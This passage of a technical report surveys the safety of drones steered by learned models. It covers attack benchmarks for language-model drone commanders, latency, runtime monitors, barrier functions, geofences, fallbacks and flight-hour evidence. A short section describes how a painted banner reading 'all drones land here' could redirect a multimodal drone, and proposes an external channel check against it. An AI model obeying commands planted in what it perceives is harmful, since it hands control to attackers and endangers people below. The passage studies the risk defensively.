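Attackers and faults can also mislead a model that has understood its instruction correctly. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tests this with simulated missions in which a language model commands a drone through tool calls. At each turn, the model receives a text report with the drone's readings, the state of the network and the results of earlier calls. During an attack, the report also contains symptoms, such as motion-sensor readings that contradict one another. The model should raise an alert within three turns and put the drone into a safer state within five, by hovering, landing, returning or slowing down.

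The total score combines three parts:

$$S = 0.35\,s_{\text{security}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{resilience}} + 0.30\,s_{\text{trust}}$$

The security part rewards a quick alert that names the right kind of weakness, and the resilience part rewards a quick move to a safe state. The trust part loses 0.2 for every call to a tool that doesn't exist and for every dangerous command during an attack. The table shows five of the 23 models, all run on the same 100 missions. The scores exclude unreadable answers.

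| Model | Raised an alert | Moved to a safe state | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 87% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 99% | 41% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 70% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 17% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 17.5% | 0.36 |

Claude Opus 4.5 raised an alert on every attack but then usually continued the mission, so an operator who watched only the alerts would think it was the safest of the five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best total, but it made 194 calls to nonexistent tools, about two per mission.

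The alert rates probably overstate how well the models detect attacks. The symptoms come with a hint that names the part of the system under attack, and both appear only during an attack. In a real attack, false sensor data carry no such label, and the chapter on satellite positioning described false signals that drift slowly enough to look normal. Every test mission includes an attack, so a model that raised an alert on every flight could also score 100%.

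Moving to a safe state is not always the right response, because an attacker could easily bring down a drone that lands at every odd reading, possibly onto a road. The low figures for some models are still worrying, because the test also accepts hovering and slowing down, which have little downside. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

*PhysAI-Bench* (Ferrag, Debbah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose the next action in a mission. Its multiple-choice questions come from generated mission dialogues, each cut off at the point of a decision. The questions give the sensor readings and network conditions at that moment, including delay and lost data. GPT-5.3 did best of 29 models, with 52.0% right on 500 questions, followed by GPT-5.2 with 49.4% and Grok 4.5 with 49.1%. With 500 questions, chance alone can shift a score by about four points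 either way, so the ranking of these three means little.

The benchmark counts the agent's next action in the dialogue as the correct answer. Sometimes another action is equally sensible, but a model that chose it would lose the point. The score therefore measures agreement with generated missions. It does not measure crash rate, because no drone flies in the test and a wrong choice has no consequences.

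Conflicting commands are a more ordinary problem than attacks. For example, a police commander might tell the drone to follow a car while a dispatcher tells it to return. Conventional software resolves such conflicts with a fixed order of priority. A language model processes all the sentences in its input together, and its choice may depend on how they are worded or which came last. The leaderboard of Ferrag and colleagues combines 175 types of threat into one score per model, so it has no separate score for handling conflicting commands.

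A sign in the street can also act as a command. Multimodal models read text in camera images and process it together with the operator's instructions. Nothing in the network strictly separates the two, so a banner that reads "all drones land here" might change the flight. An attacker could paint such a banner and would not need a radio transmitter. *α³-SecBench* and *PhysAI-Bench* give the models text but no camera images, so neither can measure this risk.

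Low resolution gives some accidental protection. At 100 metres, a full-size picture from the previous chapter's camera shows about 2.7 centimetres of ground per pixel. If a letter needs about ten pixels to be readable, 27-centimetre letters are enough. Zhou and colleagues shrink each picture to 256 pixels across, so each pixel would cover about 58 centimetres and the letters would have to be almost 6 metres tall. The protection disappears when the drone flies low or has a better computer that can process sharper pictures. The remedy is a rule outside the model that accepts commands only from the operator's own channel, which is one of the checks in the next chapter.

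### Delay and onboard computing

A model that follows instructions well may still be too slow to fly a drone. Zhou and colleagues timed four systems on the same workstation graphics card. The last column shows how far a drone moving at 10 metres per second travels during one decision.

| System | Time per decision | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Fly as Instructed | 92 milliseconds | 0.9 m |
| FastWAM | 100 milliseconds | 1.0 m |
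| OpenVLA-UAV | 210 milliseconds | 2.1 m |
| WorldVLN | 6.2 seconds | 62 m |

The stopping distances in the chapter on obstacles assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds from taking the picture to changing the motors' speed. The fastest system takes much less time than this. OpenVLA-UAV leaves less than a tenth of a second for everything else. WorldVLN takes more than six seconds, so it could not avoid an obstacle by itself and would need a separate avoidance system. That time includes generating video, but Zhao and colleagues describe a design that gets the movement directly from the prediction without drawing the frames, so WorldVLN may run faster than this test suggests.

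These times come from a workstation card, which no small drone can carry. For their real flights, Zhou and colleagues used a smaller card, the RTX 5070, and updated the path ten times a second while the controller ran 50 times a second. The desktop version of that card can draw about 250 watts, more than a one-kilogram camera drone uses to hover. Carrying it would more than halve the flying time, even without counting its weight.

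The alternative is for the drone to send its pictures by radio to a computer on the ground, which sends back the moves. This allows a larger model, but the drone then depends on the radio link to steer. A 200-millisecond delay on the link would triple the reaction time of the fastest system in the table. If the link failed, the drone would have no model on board to interpret its instruction, so it would need a fallback that runs on the drone.

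A smaller model uses less power but is somewhat less accurate. Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of the same language model as the waypoint planner. The version with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 89.3% of flights, with a collision rate of 6.0%. The version with 2 billion succeeded on 83.6%, with a collision rate of 7.0%, which is a modest loss for a model a quarter of the size. Training on the task mattered far more than size. Without it, the larger model succeeded on 3.7% of flights.

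### The developers' warnings and the pace of improvement

Cai and colleagues write that their methods "should not be regarded as a complete system" that can replace human control. They want people to be able to intervene and a geofence around the flight, because errors in perception or in understanding the instruction could cause a collision or send the drone into a hazardous area. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only places where nothing else moves. Yang and colleagues say they used a simplified model of flight and still have to add moving obstacles. Zhou and colleagues warn that fast flight leaves little time to react, and that much longer missions may need a better memory.

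These systems have nonetheless improved very quickly. In KinoUAV's tests on the same unseen map, the 2025 system TravelUAV succeeded on 12.7% of flights and collided on 24.5%, while Yang and colleagues' own 2026 system succeeded on 64.6% and collided on 8.9%. In *Fly as Instructed*, the share of flights with a collision fell from 41.5% with WorldVLN, which appeared in May 2026, to 13.2% with the November system. The developers of the newer system ran each comparison, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

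A police force flying ten missions a day with a 13.2% collision rate would have more than one collision a day. If the rate fell to a third every six months, roughly the pace of the most recent improvement, the force would still have a collision every two or three days after half a year and about one a week after a year. The actual numbers should be lower, because ordinary patrols contain fewer obstacles than the test flights did and a separate avoidance system would prevent some collisions. Even so, this trend would not justify removing the person who can stop the drone.

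For that decision, real flights matter more than another gain in simulation. Cai and colleagues' 200 tasks are the only real-world test here large enough to give a usable success rate, but newer systems probably outperform the model they used. Repeating those tasks with the November system, and counting every contact, would show how much of the progress in simulation carries over to real flights.

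## Monitors, limits and fallbacks

A drone can safely use a learned component that sometimes fails, as long as something simpler takes over in time. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and aviation regulators increasingly expect it. Its usual form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces to a 2001 publication by Sha.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, here the learned one, flies the drone without any guarantee of safety. A simple safe controller can take over from it. A monitor switches between them, using a rule that engineers have to design for each system.

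Suppose a network that follows spoken instructions steers a drone towards a wall. The monitor compares the distance to the wall with the stopping distance, and hands over to a conventional controller that brakes to a hover. Nobody has to prove anything about the network, but four other things must hold:

1. The safe controller can recover from every situation in which the switch may happen.
2. The monitor switches early enough, even if the learned controller does the worst possible thing until the switch takes effect.
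3. The monitor and the safe controller have correct information about the drone and its surroundings.
4. The learned controller cannot block the switch, for example by using up the computing time that the monitor needs.

The second condition requires extra distance. A drone at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If checking and switching take 0.2 seconds, and the network accelerates at 5 m/s² throughout, the drone covers 2.1 metres, reaches 11 m/s and then needs 12.1 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to act at 14.2 metres. The third condition is harder to meet, because a false fix or a missed cable gives both the monitor and the network wrong information.

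### Watching the learned part

Monitors differ in where they look for problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

One monitor checks the aircraft's position and tilt against the declared operating conditions. Engineers can verify its simple rules, but the conditions have to be measurable. For a self-parking car, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) grades fog by visibility in metres and rain by centimetres per hour. Another monitor compares each picture's brightness, saturation, detail and number of edges with those of the training pictures. A third checks the network's internal values and rejects a picture when they differ from those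 produced for correct answers in training.

The network got 20.2% of 2,212 test pictures wrong under a strict rule for placing the box around the runway. The table shows the share of these errors that each monitor stopped and the share of correct answers it rejected.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% |
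| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would have the same figure in both columns, and two of the three monitors come close to that. With all three running, 17.7% of the accepted answers were still wrong. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the method, and say such systems reject too much for safety-critical use.

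The picture monitor did far better than the monitor of internal values on pictures with added noise or blur. With severe noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time. The picture monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. The monitor of internal values caught 6% of the errors. It depends on the network's own processing, which the noise had also disrupted.

Comparing sensors can reveal a fault without knowledge of the network. Checking the lidar against the barometer could have done so in the December 2024 motor cut-offs. A disagreement between two sensors shows only that one of them is wrong. A third sensor makes it possible to identify the faulty one by vote, unless two of them fail together.

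### Checking an answer against known geometry

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor that uses the known shape of a runway. Their network locates the runway's four corners in the image and estimates its error on each coordinate as a standard deviation. The training loss penalises both confident errors and more uncertainty than the errors justify.

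The software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, then works out where the corners should appear from there. If $r_i$ is the gap between a marked and a calculated coordinate, and $\sigma_i$ the stated standard deviation, the score is

$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Four corners give eight coordinates, and estimating position and orientation uses six, which leaves two for the check. The 5.99 threshold from the Kalman filter example would therefore also reject about one good image in twenty here. Satellite receivers use the same method to find a faulty distance measurement.

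The version that Valentin and colleagues examined most closely located the runway corners to within 0.8 pixels on average. It was slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When they added the same error to all their validation images, the scores were clearly separated from the normal ones.

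However, they describe splitting their pictures at random, and Dario and colleagues warn that pictures of the same runway are too alike for a random split. The stated uncertainties may so be less reliable at a new airport.

The monitor also fails when all the corners are wrong in the same way. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, some aircraft position fits them perfectly and the score stays low. A drone using this check on a landing pad would have the same problem if the network marked an identical pad on the next roof.

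### Cognition envelopes: checking the plan

A drone can also fly safely while carrying out a bad plan. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a language model's decisions with evidence and methods from outside the model. A model that reviews its own plan may repeat its original mistake.

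In their example, a search drone photographs an object such as a pair of broken glasses. GPT-4o describes the object, judges whether it could belong to the missing person, proposes areas to search and decides which drone should go or whether to ask a person. Two conventional programs then check the proposal. One limits the time and battery power it may use. The other divides the region into cells and estimates the probability that the person is in cell $c$:

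$$p(c) \propto R(c)\,A(c)$$

$R(c)$ is high if the person could have walked to area $c$ since the last sighting, given their age and the slopes and rivers. $A(c)$ is high near features that lost people tend to follow, such as trails and shorelines. The program compares the proposed area with the others by rank, and with the best one by ratio. It accepts a proposal that does well on both measures, sends a borderline one to the operator, and rejects the rest. It loosens the thresholds when the probabilities are spread evenly over many areas.

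The team tested this on 350 variations of ten missions, half of them based on real searches. GPT-4o judged the relevance of 57 of 60 clues correctly, including all ten irrelevant ones. For clues near the expected area, the check accepted 53% of the proposed searches, referred 43% to the operator and rejected 5%. For distant clues, it accepted 26%, referred 30% and rejected 44%. These figures measure how strict the check is but not how often it was right, because nobody knows which searches would have found the person.

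A genuine clue in an unexpected place is a reason to update the probability map. When the program raised the probabilities around each clue before checking the searches, it accepted more of them. But it raises them whenever GPT-4o judges a clue relevant, so the check is no longer fully independent of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o mistook a stranger's hat for the missing person's, the program would raise the probability near the hat and be more likely to approve a search there. Ten irrelevant clues are too few to show how often this would happen.

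The language model took about 12 seconds per clue, and the probability check took between 3 seconds and a minute. Both are fast enough for planning a search but far too slow for steering the drone.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to cars by checking whether a command still lets the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. On a drone, such a check could reject a detour that would leave too little battery to fly home.

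A simpler rule can guard against the banner from the previous chapter that reads "all drones land here". The software can compare the destination in each plan with the last authenticated message from the operator's station and reject any change without a matching message. This would not stop a false sign from making the drone mistake another building for "the warehouse", because the instruction itself would not have changed.

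### The control barrier function

A monitor that switches controllers takes control away from the network entirely. A control barrier function corrects only as much of each command as safety requires. Let $h$ be a safety margin that is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative.

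For a drone flying straight at a wall, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $a$ the strongest braking available. The useful margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If $u$ is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, the margin changes at the rate $\dot h = -v - vu/a$. Full braking, $u = -a$, makes this zero, so the drone can always keep the margin it has. Putting the rate into the condition gives

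$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The table uses a speed of 10 m/s, braking of 5 m/s² and $\alpha$ = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Margin | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | Accelerating at up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | Holding speed |
| 15 m | 5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | Full braking only |
| 8 m | −2 m | Nothing the drone can do is enough |

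In the last row, the drone hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking. The guarantee holds only if the drone starts with a positive margin and can brake as hard as the formula assumes. A tailwind or a heavy parcel can prevent it from braking that hard.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) tests a safety filter in simulation. At each moment, the filter picks the allowed acceleration closest to the ordinary controller's command. On a route past three round obstacles, the drone went 1.4 metres into the forbidden zone without the filter and stayed just outside it with the filter. With acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s², however, the filter found no allowed command at 352 moments, and the drone's centre passed about 0.7 metres inside an obstacle. With several obstacles, the filter can also get stuck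 because avoiding one means approaching another.

With the filter, the simulated drone came within a millimetre of the zone's edge. The zone's 0.45-metre safety margin therefore has to cover every error in position, and a satellite fix can easily be off by 5 metres.

Real flights have so far avoided this problem. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three collision-free flights among obstacles, but they took place in a netted area where a motion-capture system measured the drone's position 240 times a second.

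### Safety Nets

When engineers know the right answer for every possible input, they can check a network completely. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one advising turns and the other climbs or descents. The original advice tables are too big for aircraft computers, so small networks learn them. The engineers then run every entry through the networks and store the ones a network gets wrong in a smaller table, the Safety Net, which the software checks before using a network.

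The networks reproduced 99.65% of the turning advice and 97.77% of the climbing advice. With their Safety Nets, the systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for a full table.

The combined system always gives the table's answer at the points in the table. Between those points, the software uses the nearest one, and no proof covers the difference. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (61 m/s), so it would not suit a drone patrolling at 15 m/s. The method cannot check a person detector, because nobody can list every possible picture with its right answer.

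### Geofences

A geofence has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. At 15 m/s a drone needs 27 metres to stop, and if its position estimate may be off by 5 metres, the software has to start braking 32 metres before the boundary. Wind blowing towards the boundary increases this distance.

A geofence protects only the area its coordinates define. On 21 December 2024, several drones lost control during a light show in Orlando, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that the operator never sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees, which left the geofence too close to the crowd. A rotation of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres.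 Like the other light-show accidents, this one is evidence about geofences, not learned models.

A false position fix has the same effect in flight. If the drone's position estimate is off by 40 metres, its fence effectively shifts by the same distance, and the software may report no violation while the drone hovers over a school. A second tracker with its own satellite receiver would help against a software fault but not against spoofing, which requires the camera cross-checks described earlier. The software can also allow a longer braking distance as its position uncertainty grows.

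### Choosing a fallback

Every fallback is dangerous somewhere.

| Fallback | Over a crowd | In strong wind | With a low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Any later failure drops the drone on people | Works only if the drone can fly faster than the wind | Uses up the power needed for landing |
| Land at once | Spinning propellers come down among people | The drone may drift or tip over | Often the best choice if the ground is clear |
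| Return to base | Leaves the crowd but may cross others | A headwind can multiply the flight time | The drone may fall on the way |
| Parachute | Softens the impact but cannot steer | Can drift a long way | Works if it has its own power |
| Human takeover | A person can look for a gap | A person may react too slowly to gusts | Leaves little time to understand the problem |

Wind makes it easy to underestimate the battery needed to return. A drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s and a 10 m/s tailwind covers 3 kilometres in two minutes, but the flight back takes ten. A rule that starts the return at a fixed battery level can therefore be safe on a calm day but leave too little charge to get back on a windy one. Wind also moves a drone that is descending by parachute. If the parachute opens at 60 metres and the drone falls at 5 m/s, it takes 12 seconds to land, and an 8 m/s wind carries it 96 metres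 in that time.

Some fallbacks depend on the function that has just failed. A drone that no longer has a reliable position estimate can't fly home and may not be able to hover in place. It can still land if it finds a clear spot.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) examines a system in which one network finds possible landing spots in the camera image and a monitor rejects any that seem to contain forbidden ground. A strict monitor scores well if the test counts only the bad spots it rejects. It is more useful to compare where the drone would land with and without the monitor, because rejecting a good spot may send the drone to a worse one.

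A landing rule also has to distinguish ground from water. In the 2023 Melbourne light show, as many as 440 drones tried to make emergency landings in a river, according to Technology Innovation Institute's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*.

### One operator, several drones

Human takeover works only if the operator has time for the drone in trouble. Tests at NASA's Langley centre suggested that supervising more than four aircraft would be problematic, according to a consultant quoted by Aerospace America. Politowicz, one of the researchers, cautioned that the limit depends on what the operator has to do. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations. An article by a software vendor on Police1 also gives four as the number for police forces, which leaves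 them little margin when things go wrong.

The number of drones an operator supervises may matter less than how much the operator has to communicate. DroneLife (2026) reports research from a July 2025 meeting at Langley which found that communication demands affected workload and performance most. Four drones over a quiet industrial estate could be easier to supervise than two at a robbery where officers and a dispatcher are on the radio. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi UAS Components* reviews about 100 studies, most of which tested surveillance and search, so their results should apply better to police patrol than to parcel delivery.

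DroneLife reports that people who passively watch automated drones gradually stop noticing anomalies. Better automation could make this worse, because operators would intervene less often and be less prepared when they have to step in.

Several drones can also need help at once. If jamming affects four drones and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the last one waits 90 seconds. It would be 81 metres from its estimated position by then if it flew on motion sensors alone, with the accelerometer error from the earlier example.

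### Errors in the monitor

Suppose a learned part makes a dangerous error in one flight in 1,000, and its monitor misses 1% of such errors. If the two fail independently, an error gets through about once in 100,000 flights. But if half the errors happen in fog, and the monitor misses 80% of those because its training images, like the learned part's, lacked fog, an error gets through about once in 2,500 flights.

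A second copy of the same monitor would not help, because it would share the first one's faults. *GURU* notes that faults shared by identical copies of software are the main concern in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors. A lidar that checks a camera's distance estimate is a better monitor than another network trained on the same pictures, although fog affects both lidar and cameras.

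Needless fallbacks can cancel out the benefit of a monitor. Let $p$ be the chance of a dangerous error in a flight, $m$ the share that the monitor misses, $f$ the chance of a needless fallback and $k$ the chance that a fallback itself ends in an accident. If every missed error causes an accident, the risk per flight is about

$$p\,m + \big(p\,(1-m) + f\big)\,k$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, $m$ = 10% and $k$ = 1%, the monitor reduces the risk as long as needless fallbacks occur in fewer than about 9% of flights. Above that rate, the drone would be safer without the monitor. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks would cause a needless fallback in about 45% of ten-minute flights, if the false alarms were independent.

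Engineers therefore make the response gradual. The software can discard one doubtful picture, slow the drone after several and land it only if the problem lasts. *Synergistic Simplex* also describes designs in which the safe part passes information to the complex part, so that the complex part can correct itself before a switch is needed.

The strongest reply to objections about monitors is to measure how often they miss dangerous errors and how often they trigger needless fallbacks in the places where the drone will fly. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors takes about 300 independent cases without a miss, and showing that fewer than 1% of flights have a needless fallback takes about 300 flights without one. Normal operation provides those flights fairly quickly, but engineers have to create most of the dangerous cases on purpose.

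## Test evidence, service records and aviation rules

The formula behind the 300 clean cases in the previous chapter also applies to flight hours. We can use it to calculate how much an accident-free record can prove.

### What flight hours can prove

Suppose a drone's failures are independent and occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of flying $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the rate is the value that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

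$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A maker that wants to show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours needs 30,000 hours without a failure. Twenty drones flying four hours a day would reach that total in just over a year. If one fails before then, the fleet has to fly longer.

| Failures during the test | Hours needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 |
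|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

A drone with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 hours is twice as reliable as the target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. At one failure in 100,000 hours the chance is 74%, so a maker needs a drone about ten times as reliable as the target to be fairly confident of passing.

Regulators have used flights without serious failures as direct evidence of reliability. For the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone, FAA (2022) required "durability and reliability" flights with no failure that made the drone crash, go out of control or leave its permitted area. Every flight counts once testing starts, so the maker cannot leave out unsuccessful ones. The FAA first proposed basing the tests on how many people lived below, but after public comments it based them on the limits of the drone's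 operating environment. Wingcopter did not ask for approval to fly in known icing, so passing the tests would not show how the drone performs in those conditions.

### Updates, new cities and new seasons

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change that rate. In December 2024, Amazon's drones cut their own motors in the air after an update, and their hours on the old software were no evidence about the new version. If the fleet of 20 drones gets an update every month, each version flies about 2,400 hours, so a month without failures shows only that the rate is below one in 800 hours.

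Hours flown before an update still count as evidence for a function if engineers can show that the update did not affect it. A new video format, for example, has no effect on the motors. This is much harder to show for a retrained network, because training can adjust all of its weights at once and nobody can tell from the weights which situations it now handles differently. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early learned models in military aircraft stay fixed after training and operate only within defined conditions. This preserves the test evidence, but the model's known mistakes remain until the next approved version.

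A new city changes the mix of conditions. Suppose only 300 of the 30,000 failure-free hours were in fog. The upper limit on the failure rate in fog is then one in 100 hours. In a city with fog for a tenth of the flying time, the same record is consistent with a failure every 1,000 hours, ten times the rate the maker thought it had ruled out. Detectors can get worse at a new site even in good weather, as the patrol detectors did when their false alarms rose to several times the allowed rate.

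Seasons have the same effect. A fleet that starts in April and finishes its 30,000 hours in October has never flown over snow, and snow made the Denver map-matching system lose its position.

Flight hours also have to be independent. Two of Amazon's drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart because they flew the same route with the same software. When performance depends on the ground below, 30,000 hours over ten fixed routes are closer to ten independent tests than to 30,000.

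### Simulation and track tests

Engineers can avoid some of this flying by estimating separately how often a danger comes up and how often the drone fails to deal with it. Suppose a drone meets an unmapped crane in its path once every 500 hours. If it then avoids a crane in 300 out of 300 staged approaches on a test track, its failure rate is below 1%, and it should hit a crane less than once in 50,000 hours. Showing this by ordinary flying would take 150,000 hours.

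The shortcut works only if the cranes at the track are like the ones in town. Three hundred approaches to one yellow crane at noon would not show how well the drone detects a grey lattice boom against cloud. The estimate of how often the drone encounters cranes must also be right, and it may be too low for a district where a surge in construction has just begun.

Simulation can cover far more cases than real flights can, including ones too dangerous to stage. But simulated hours count as evidence only if the simulator reproduces the causes of real failures. A simulator would have revealed the fault behind Amazon's motor cut-offs only if it modelled false lidar echoes. AirVLN-R1, the instruction-following model, succeeded only about half as often on its real tasks as on its simulated ones.

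A manufacturer can check a simulator by flying the same scenario in simulation and on a test track. If the real drone first detects a cable at 12 metres and the simulated one at 20, the simulation will produce too few cable strikes, and the manufacturer has to correct the camera model. Simulation is most useful for finding failures, which the manufacturer can then stage on the track to see whether they also happen to the real drone.

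### What operators have to report

A crash rate is calculated from the number of crashes and the number of flights or flight hours, but US rules require operators to report only some crashes.

Under Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, the pilot must report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures someone, knocks them unconscious, or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The NTSB counts a drone crash as an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness certificate or approval suffers substantial damage. This is why the NTSB investigated a damaged Amazon drone at a test range in Oregon, where nobody was hurt, but not the one that cut an internet cable in Waco and came down largely intact.

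If a drone without such an approval falls beside a crowd but hits no one, the crash may meet neither reporting threshold. Police forces may have further reporting duties under their FAA permissions, but the public cannot count on finding every crash in a federal database.

### Police fleets

A New York Police Department (NYPD) Skydio X10 drone fell and burned near the World Cup fan zone on 30 June 2026. sUAS News reports that nobody was hurt and that firefighters secured the scene within about 45 minutes.

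Skydio, the drone's maker, disputes the police account of a malfunction. It said it had examined the available flight logs and found no evidence of a safety malfunction that could have caused the fall. This evidence is limited because the logs contain only what the drone's sensors measured before the power or the recording stopped, and because Skydio did the analysis itself.

Another NYPD X10 had caught fire on 12 May 2025 after landing on the roof of a police station in Crown Heights. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, blamed wear in the battery connector. The company then said it had found a pattern in the drone's data that would give early warning of such wear. If the same fault caused the 2026 fall, the warning either failed or was not in use. Neither fire is evidence of an error by a learned model, but the risk to people below depends on the rate of crashes from all causes.

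The NYPD flew 2,595 drone operations in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, it would have flown about 5,200 by the end of June. With one known fall, the best estimate is one fall per 5,200 operations, but allowing for chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 930 to one in 200,000. It is probably higher than the best estimate, because news outlets might not have reported a drone that fell on an empty roof.

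The strongest independent study of a police drone programme measured response times. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes a randomised trial that the criminologist Scott Mourtgos ran with the Montgomery County police in Maryland from December 2025 to April 2026. In 652 deployments, the median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for a patrol. When the police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. Response times also improved on calls without a drone, presumably because patrols had fewer calls to attend.

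The trial supports the claim that these drones save officers' time, but it is weak evidence about safety and even weaker evidence about autonomy. The university's account gives no crash figures. Even if none of the 652 flights crashed, the upper limit on the crash rate would be about one in 220 flights. Human pilots flew the drones, and a rooftop pilot had to keep each one in sight. Mourtgos has joined a grant application to study drones that launch from docks without a rooftop pilot. Those flights would be closer to the ones this report covers.

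In 19.5% of deployments, about 127, the drone pilot decided that no officer needed to attend. A wrong report in one of these cases could leave a victim without help. If the county followed up all 127 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Following up would be easy because the callers' numbers are already on file.

### Delivery fleets

Delivery companies publish miles flown more readily than crash counts. Zipline advertises more than 100 million miles of autonomous flight, or about 1.7 million hours at 60 miles per hour. If no one was seriously injured in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about one serious injury per 550,000 hours, which would be a strong record.

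Zipline's injury record is much less useful for judging how often its drones crash, because a drone can fall in a field without injuring anyone. A fleet's injury rate depends on where its drones fly as well as how reliably they fly, so Zipline's record over the countryside does not apply to a company that lowers parcels into suburban gardens.

News reports and NTSB records describe five Amazon MK30 drones that hit cranes, cables or buildings around ordinary deliveries between October 2025 and November 2026. The collision rate can't be calculated without the total number of deliveries, which Amazon could provide. Five collisions in 100,000 deliveries would be one in 20,000, and five in a million would be one in 200,000.

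### A safety case for map matching

Makers cannot prove safety by flight hours alone, so they need a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists questions that a safety case should address for a learned function. They cover what the function is for, where it must not be used, how representative its data are, whether the tests include abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance falls after approval.

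If a drone matches its camera view to a map when it loses its satellite signal, its safety case might begin with the claim that, in the declared conditions, a false position fix leads to a dangerous event less than once in 100,000 flight hours.

**Operating conditions.** The maker has to describe them in terms that the drone or its operator can check.

| Declared condition | Check |
|---|---|
| Daylight | Clock and camera exposure |
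| 80 to 120 metres above the ground | Downward laser |
| Visibility of at least 3 kilometres | Weather station at the dock |
| No lying snow | Weather report and a check on the picture |
| Map less than a year old | Date stored with the map |
| Named districts of one city | The drone's own position estimate |

The last check is circular because the drone uses its position to confirm that it is in the area where its positioning works, so a large enough false fix would pass. Writing the conditions is hard for other reasons too. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's approach depends heavily on defining them but gives no further guidance on how to do it.

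Test data must cover combinations of conditions. Four seasons, three kinds of daylight, two height bands and six kinds of district give 144 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in each would take 300 independent places per combination, or 43,200 places, and few cities have 300 distinct industrial estates. Engineers therefore pool the combinations and assume, for example, that low sun reduces accuracy as much over factories as over houses.

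The maker tests map matching on whole districts and dates held out from training, and can also test it on every ordinary flight. While satellite reception is good, the drone can run map matching in the background and compare the result with its satellite position, without acting on the match. Twenty drones would collect 300 hours of such comparisons in four days.

**Errors and hazards.** The maker then has to connect a false fix to harm. A simple version multiplies four numbers:

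$$\lambda_{\text{danger}} = s \cdot r \cdot m \cdot h$$

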